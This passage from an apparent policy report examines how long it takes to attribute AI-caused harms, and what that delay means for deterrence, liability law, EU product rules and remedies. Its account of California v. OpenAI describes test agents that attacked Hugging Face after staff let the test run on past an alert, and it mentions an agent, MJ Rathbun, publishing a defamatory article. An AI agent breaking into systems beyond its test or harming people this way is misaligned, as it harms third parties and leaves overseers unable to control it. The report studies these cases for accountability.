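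Nothing else on the list would have changed the median as much. If investigators had solved the Arup and MJ Rathbun cases in 30 days each, the median would have fallen from 45 days to 30. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had compared evidence as soon as Hugging Face detected the attack, it would have stayed at 45. But four of the eleven cases come from Anthropic, so this calculation overstates how much reading logs would help with AI harms in general. Reading logs would not help a fraud victim who doesn't know which vendor has them.

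Missing logs are harder to measure than unread ones, because they can make a case permanently unsolvable, as may have happened with MJ Rathbun.

Self-hosted tools have no rank because none of the eleven cases is known to have involved one. Self-hosting could still cause long delays. When a criminal runs a model privately and leaves no trace of it, outsiders may never learn that the tool was self-hosted, so the worst delays would show up in the table only as cases with an unknown system.

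Once someone knew the answer, publication was usually quick, taking one day in OpenAI's case and 16 in Kramer's.

### How cyberattacks compare

Researchers have much more data on how long it takes to attribute cyberattacks. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by the University of Heidelberg, records politically relevant attacks and the public statements that blame someone for them. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024.

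In EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which covers attributions recorded since 2022, most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take 50 months or longer. The figures for the AI cases look similar but measure something different. Excluding Grok, eight of the AI cases have a publicly named operator, and seven of those operators were named within four months.

| | The AI cases | EuRepoC |
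|---|---|---|
| What an attribution names | The system and the operator, separately | The actor responsible, often a hacking group or a state |
| What counts as one observation | An incident, up to the first public naming | Each attribution, so one incident can count several times |
| Incidents nobody has attributed | Stay in the calculation as open cases | Add no delay to the tracker's figures |
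| A perpetrator's claim under an alias | Does not identify the operator | Counts as self-attribution |
| Harms included | Fraud, defamation, sexual images and intrusions | Breaches of a computer system's confidentiality, integrity or availability |

The last difference excludes most of the harms in the AI table. EuRepoC's *Codebook* (2023) includes failed attacks only if the attacker got into the target's network. The robocall, the Arup video call, Grok's images and Google's false statements involved no known break-in. Probably only the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four incidents would pass that test, and they might not be political enough to qualify.

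EuRepoC's delays look shorter than they would if unattributed incidents were included. Counting every attribution separately may make them look longer, because a government may blame a group long after a security company has. EuRepoC's *Glossary* also defines average attribution time as running from the year an incident started, which is too coarse to compare with delays of 4 or 12 days.

Whether attackers identify themselves makes the largest difference to how long attribution takes. Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, usually name themselves as part of the extortion. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) reports that 23 of the 41 ransomware attacks recorded in EU countries in 2025 were publicly attributed to such a group. Most of these attributions did not include a country of origin, let alone a person. By that standard,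 the attack on Shambaugh was attributed on the first day, because the agent published under the name MJ Rathbun.

Finding out who is behind an alias can take years. The group NoName057(16) appeared in March 2022 and became known for flooding European websites with traffic. Most observers treated it as a band of pro-Russian volunteers. In December 2025, the United States and its partners said that an organisation established on behalf of the Kremlin had created it. Attribution took almost no time if the alias counts as the operator, but about 45 months if the organisation does.

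Governments can also be slow to state publicly what others already suspect. Hackers broke into Germany's air traffic control company in August 2024, and the media soon pointed to Russia, but Germany didn't officially blame a Russian state-sponsored group until 2025, according to Rottinger and colleagues. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, examined five older attacks and found that months or years passed before the EU imposed sanctions. As in the robocall case, official consequences came well after the first credible attribution.

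EuRepoC also reports that attribution is getting faster. That may be true, but attribution would look faster for recent incidents anyway, because the slow cases have not been attributed yet. Rottinger and colleagues found that most of the 2025 attacks on companies providing digital services to European municipalities were still unattributed in February 2026. For the same reason, the short delays in this summer's AI cases are not evidence that investigators have become faster since 2024.

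## What slow attribution does to liability and deterrence

Someone planning a scam, or a company deciding how carefully to test a model, can weigh the gain against the sanction they expect if they cause harm. Economists have modelled this choice since Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. With delay included, the expected sanction is

*E* = *p* × *S* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Here *p* is the probability that a court or regulator holds the person liable, *S* is the size of the sanction, *t* is the delay in years and *r* is the yearly rate at which the person discounts future costs. The table uses a sanction of $100,000 and a rate of 5%.

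| Probability of liability | Delay | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | $60,000 |
| 60% | One year | $57,143 |
| 30% | None | $30,000 |
| 30% | One year | $28,571 |

A one-year delay reduces the expected sanction by about 5%, while a fall in the probability of a sanction from 60% to 30% halves it. A delay alone would have to last about 14 years to halve it. An extra 45 days, the median time to public system attribution in the eleven cases, would reduce it by only 0.6%.

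Some people discount the future more steeply. At 50% a year, a one-year delay removes a third of the expected sanction, still less than halving the probability would remove. Courts can also add interest to an award, which offsets some of the discount. If slow attribution seriously weakens deterrence, it probably does so by making liability less likely, leaving the defendant with less to pay, or letting the harm continue.

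### How delay reduces the expected sanction

Slow attribution weakens liability and deterrence most directly through lost evidence. Suppose a victim has a 60% chance of winning with the vendor's logs and a 30% chance without them. If vendors delete the logs in half of all cases before anyone asks for them, the average chance falls to 45%. That weakens deterrence about as much as a six-year delay with the evidence intact.

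If attribution takes longer than the legal time limit for suing, the chance of liability can fall to zero. In California, for example, a person normally has one year to sue for defamation. If that limit applied to the article MJ Rathbun published about Shambaugh on 11 February 2026, 68 days would have remained on 5 December, when MJ Rathbun's operator was still anonymous.

Delay also lets an offender keep earning. A scam that makes $2,000 a day covers an expected sanction of $60,000 after 30 days. Making offenders surrender their profits helps only if they are caught. With a 60% chance of liability, the scammer expects to keep 40% of the profits, so the scam needs 75 days to cover the same sanction.

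Finally, the defendant may be unable to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. This can make a worthwhile precaution seem not worth its cost. Suppose this person runs an agent with a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, and $2,500 worth of extra care would cut the chance to 4%. The care prevents $6,000 of expected damage but saves the operator only $1,800 in expected liability.

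That calculation assumes strict liability, under which people pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, someone who takes proper care owes nothing, so the same precaution would save the operator $3,000 and be worth taking. Shavell finds that the problem is generally less severe under negligence for this reason. But a negligence claim requires evidence of how careful the operator was, and that evidence may disappear before anyone knows which operator to ask for it.

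Large companies can face the same problem if the potential harm is big enough. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions of dollars in losses. Slow attribution makes the problem worse when a defendant spends or hides money in the meantime, as fraudsters often do. The case of Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire robocall, shows that quick attribution doesn't guarantee payment.

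### What studies of punishment have found

The research broadly supports the model's emphasis on probability. Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats*, surveyed 252 University of Arizona students about drinking and driving. The certainty and severity of punishment predicted offending, but its speed did not. Certainty was a much more robust deterrent than severity, which mattered less to students who focused on the present.

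Consequences outside the law, such as the damage a conviction might do to someone's reputation, deterred the students at least as much as the legal penalty did. An operator who stays anonymous avoids both. But the students were asked about only one offence, and professional fraudsters may think differently.

Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, tested how the speed of punishment affects real offenders, using traffic cameras in a Czech town near Prague. They studied about 14,250 speeding tickets from a period when a backlog delayed some by up to three months. They then arranged for the authority to send another 11,250 tickets, randomly assigned to go out either within four days of the offence or later, typically after two to four weeks.

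After receiving a ticket, drivers became 34 to 44% less likely to speed, and the effect lasted. The researchers found no reliable difference between fast and slow tickets, although drivers who got their tickets sooner also slowed down sooner. Delays of four weeks or more also cut the share of fines paid on time by 7 to 9%, perhaps because a late ticket suggested that the authority would be slow to chase payment.

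This comes close to testing delay alone, since the camera had recorded the number plate however late the ticket was. Most deepfake frauds leave no evidence as useful as that. The study also measured how drivers behaved after being caught, not whether the prospect of a fast ticket deterred them beforehand, and the typical fine was only about $40.

Many experts expected speed to matter more. Of the crime researchers Dušek and Traxler surveyed, 48% thought speed played a major role in deterrence, although 35% knew of no evidence on the question. Supporters of swift punishment often cite a Hawaiian probation programme that promised immediate punishment, but it changed speed, certainty and severity together, and later trials failed to reproduce its results.

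### When better detection makes deterrence worse

If certainty matters most, better attribution should improve deterrence. It usually does, but Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show that there are exceptions. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to retaliate. Each attacker compares the benefit of attacking with the cost of retaliation multiplied by

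*c* = *P*(retaliation if they attack) − *P*(retaliation if nobody attacks)

The second term accounts for false alarms, which can lead to punishment when there was no attack. If an attacker faces a 60% chance of retaliation after attacking and none otherwise, *c* is 60 percentage points. If a careless defender creates a 20% chance of retaliation even without an attack, *c* falls to 40 points, and attacking becomes more attractive.

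In the model, attackers can also hide behind one another. Baliga and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which Iran must decide whether Israel or Saudi Arabia has attacked it, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure. Iran then gets better at detecting Israeli attacks, but some of the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | One third | None |
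| Israeli attacks that look Saudi | None | One third |
| Chance that Israel attacks when it can | 80% | 100% |
| Chance that Saudi Arabia attacks when it can | 50% | 100% |

Before the change, evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is conclusive, and evidence pointing to Israel is right 76% of the time. Afterwards, an attack that looks Saudi could easily be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks more often, and some of its attacks look Israeli. Evidence pointing to Israel is now right only 67% of the time, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel too.

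Something similar could happen if a platform began flagging far more synthetic recordings with a classifier that often confused one generator with another. The platform would detect more abuse but have less reason to trust any attribution to a specific generator.

Better evidence can also weaken deterrence by raising expectations. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. If they then see an attack from North Korean servers without that code, they may doubt that North Korea was responsible and not retaliate, although they would have done so before the discovery. In Baliga and colleagues' numerical example, the discovery raises the chance of an attack from a quarter to a third. Watermarks could have this effect if courts came to expect them. A fraudster who removed the watermark might then be harder to convict than before watermarks existed.

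These results depend on attackers having some idea of how good the defender's evidence is, and a casual scammer may have none. In the model, some improvements never weaken deterrence, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks without making it harder to tell who carried them out.

### Suing without a name

Courts and legislatures have long dealt with defendants who are hard to identify. Under a discovery rule, the time limit for suing starts when the victim learns, or reasonably should have learned, of the injury and its cause, rather than when the injury happened. This could help an organisation that learned months later that an AI agent had broken into its systems.

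But a discovery rule may not extend the deadline for suing until the victim learns whom to sue. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled that a woman had sued too late over injuries she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She had suspected the drug for years but did not know which company had made it. Courts also often refuse to apply discovery rules to statements that anyone could have read, so such a rule might not help Shambaugh.

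California expects people in this position to sue an unnamed "Doe" defendant and add the name later. If they follow the rules, the court treats the claim against the named person as though it had been filed with the original lawsuit. Filing also lets them seek subpoenas, which in the MJ Rathbun case could have gone to GitHub or suspected model vendors.

Most federal appeals courts don't allow a claimant to replace "Doe" with a defendant's real name after the time limit for suing. A court may also require evidence that the claim has merit before it unmasks an anonymous writer, because people have good reasons to criticise the powerful anonymously. A subpoena for logs won't help if they no longer exist.

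Market-share liability applies when the product type is known but the maker is not. As many as 200 companies made the drug DES, and victims often could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a victim to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it could not have supplied the pills. A company with 30% of the market would pay $30,000 of a $100,000 loss.

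Market-share liability would be difficult to apply to AI. The DES pills were essentially identical, whereas voice generators differ in how well they prevent misuse. A company that checks its customers carefully might have 30% of the market but account for only 5% of the fraud, so charging it for 30% of the losses would penalise it for its rivals' failures and weaken its incentive to be careful. Developers of free models may have no sales from which to calculate a share. The rule would also leave the scammer unidentified.

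### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and several provisions address cases where that person lacks evidence or cannot identify the responsible company.

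| Problem | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| The company has the technical evidence | Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence |
| The company does not disclose it | The court presumes that the product was defective |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult | The court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely |
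| No responsible company in the EU can be identified | A distributor may be liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
| The responsible company's name emerges late | The three-year time limit starts only when the claimant knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company |

Companies can rebut the presumptions, and most claims expire ten years after the product reached the market. Even so, the last rule in the table is much more favorable to victims than *Jolly*, because the limitation period does not start until they can reasonably identify the company.

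The first two rules address the problem in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where Tesla said it could not find crash data that it had. Under the directive, a court could have presumed a defect if Tesla had failed to comply with a disclosure order, which would have given the company a strong reason to search its servers thoroughly.

Few of the other cases would qualify. Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It does not cover Arup's stolen money or Wolf River's lost customers. A person depicted in an AI-generated sexual image might claim for psychological harm but would have to show that the generator was defective. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

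The presumptions are most useful after system attribution, because a court must know which company is involved before it can order that company to disclose evidence. The directive helps a claimant prove that a known medical device was defective more than it helps them find out which program cloned a voice.

The European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The directive would have covered claims based on fault, including claims by businesses and against operators. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing harm, but claimants would still have had to identify a suspected system before seeking disclosure. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. Such claims still depend on each country's own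 law.

### California v. OpenAI

A case can raise difficult legal questions even when attribution is quick. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, 118 days after the company publicly acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta had begun investigating OpenAI after the attack. Neither side disputes that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

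The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or interferes with the whole community. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled such tests.

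In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. That other laboratories have the same problem may make OpenAI's conduct look less unusual, but it also supports the state's claim that the danger was foreseeable.

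The parties may also disagree about what OpenAI knew and when. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's technical report, however, the company's own alert came first. The June alert, after which staff let the test continue, probably matters more for fault.

Causation is also complicated because the agents used leaked credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software, so OpenAI could argue that others contributed to the harm. California could reply that those weaknesses would not have mattered if OpenAI had stopped the test in June. A court may have to decide how likely the attack would have been with better monitoring, which cannot be determined directly from the logs.

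Even the size of the sanction is uncertain. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, the maximum would be $1.75 million, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting one for each Californian who read a misleading statement about safety could produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, but the profits from testing a model that was never released may be hard to calculate.

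The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This is also the economic argument for liability, since a company that doesn't pay for the harm it risks has too little reason to prevent it. Liability can deter harm only through the people who decide how to test and monitor AI agents, because the agents themselves don't weigh up fines.

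Other disputes also begin with a known system. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit filed in 2023 over nH Predict, an algorithm that UnitedHealth allegedly used to deny care to elderly patients. The families allege a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth says the algorithm was only a guide and that people made every coverage decision. The court must still establish who relied on the algorithm and how much.

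Public pressure does not reliably make up for slow courts. Among the incidents Richards and colleagues examined, seven with tagged responses involved a company's own system harming its users. In three, authorities held the company to account, sometimes under existing trade or data protection law. The responses in the other four were mostly insubstantial. Seven incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that an applicable law may matter more for accountability than identifying the company responsible.

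### Remedies that need no attribution

Some victims can get help without knowing who harmed them. Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The victim has to identify the image and state that they did not consent to its publication, but does not have to say who made it or which AI tool they used.

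A two-day deadline may help someone whose image is spreading more than a lawsuit that takes two years. But the victim has to find each platform that hosts the image, and the search may miss altered copies. The law also protects platforms that remove material in good faith and gives the person who posted an image no formal way to contest its removal, so platforms have an incentive to remove lawful images when in doubt.

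Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most individuals and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. A victim can get the money back even if nobody finds the fraudster or learns whether a caller's voice was synthetic.

This also gives banks a reason to block suspicious transfers and close mule accounts, which they are better placed to do than most customers. Critics worry that refunds make customers less careful, so banks can refuse some claims if the customer was grossly negligent. Arup would not have qualified for a refund, because it is a large company and the transfers took place in Hong Kong.

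A company like Arup can instead buy fraud insurance, which may pay out even if no one is arrested. But many people who couldn't cover the full harm they might cause to others will reasonably choose not to buy liability insurance. Shavell observes that someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they could never have paid themselves.

Governments can make this insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that making it compulsory tends to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but can increase it when they cannot. An insurer could more easily check whether a company isolates its test agents from the internet than watch someone running an agent at home. If the operator were unidentified, liability insurance would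 not pay the victims unless a common fund covered them, as some countries' funds do for victims of hit-and-run drivers.

With these remedies available, there is less reason to make victims wait for help until the harm is attributed. The remedies do much less to deter offenders, who may keep the money after a bank refunds the victim or make a new image after a platform removes the old one. Banks and platforms can make these harms less profitable, but stopping a persistent offender usually requires identifying who operated the AI system.

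### The cost of naming the wrong party

Pressure to act quickly can lead investigators to accuse the wrong party. In 1998, the US Department of Defense discovered intrusions into military networks while the country was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to originate. According to Baliga and colleagues, the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

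Attackers can also plant false clues. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean network addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. People investigating AI harms face similar risks because attackers can forge a generator's fingerprint or work through someone else's account. A false accusation weakens deterrence, harms an innocent person and gives the real offender more time.

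Blame may fall on the AI system alone. Killoran and Park argue that people tend to blame the visible system, which can shield the engineers, executives and institutions whose decisions shaped it. They still think this blame is useful evidence. For example, complaints that staff could not overrule an algorithm may show that its deployer gave it too much authority.

How much confidence an investigator needs depends on what they plan to do. If acting against the right party brings a benefit *B* and acting against the wrong one does harm *L*, it is worth acting when the probability *q* of being right satisfies

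*q* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

If a wrong accusation does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the investigator should be more than 75% sure before publishing a name. Asking a vendor to preserve one account's logs does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If that harm is a tenth of the benefit when the suspicion is right, a 10% chance of being right is enough to justify the request.

An investigator who is 60% sure today and expects to be 95% sure in a month can act quickly without giving up accuracy. They can immediately ask the vendor to preserve the logs and the bank to hold a suspicious payment, then wait a month before naming anyone.
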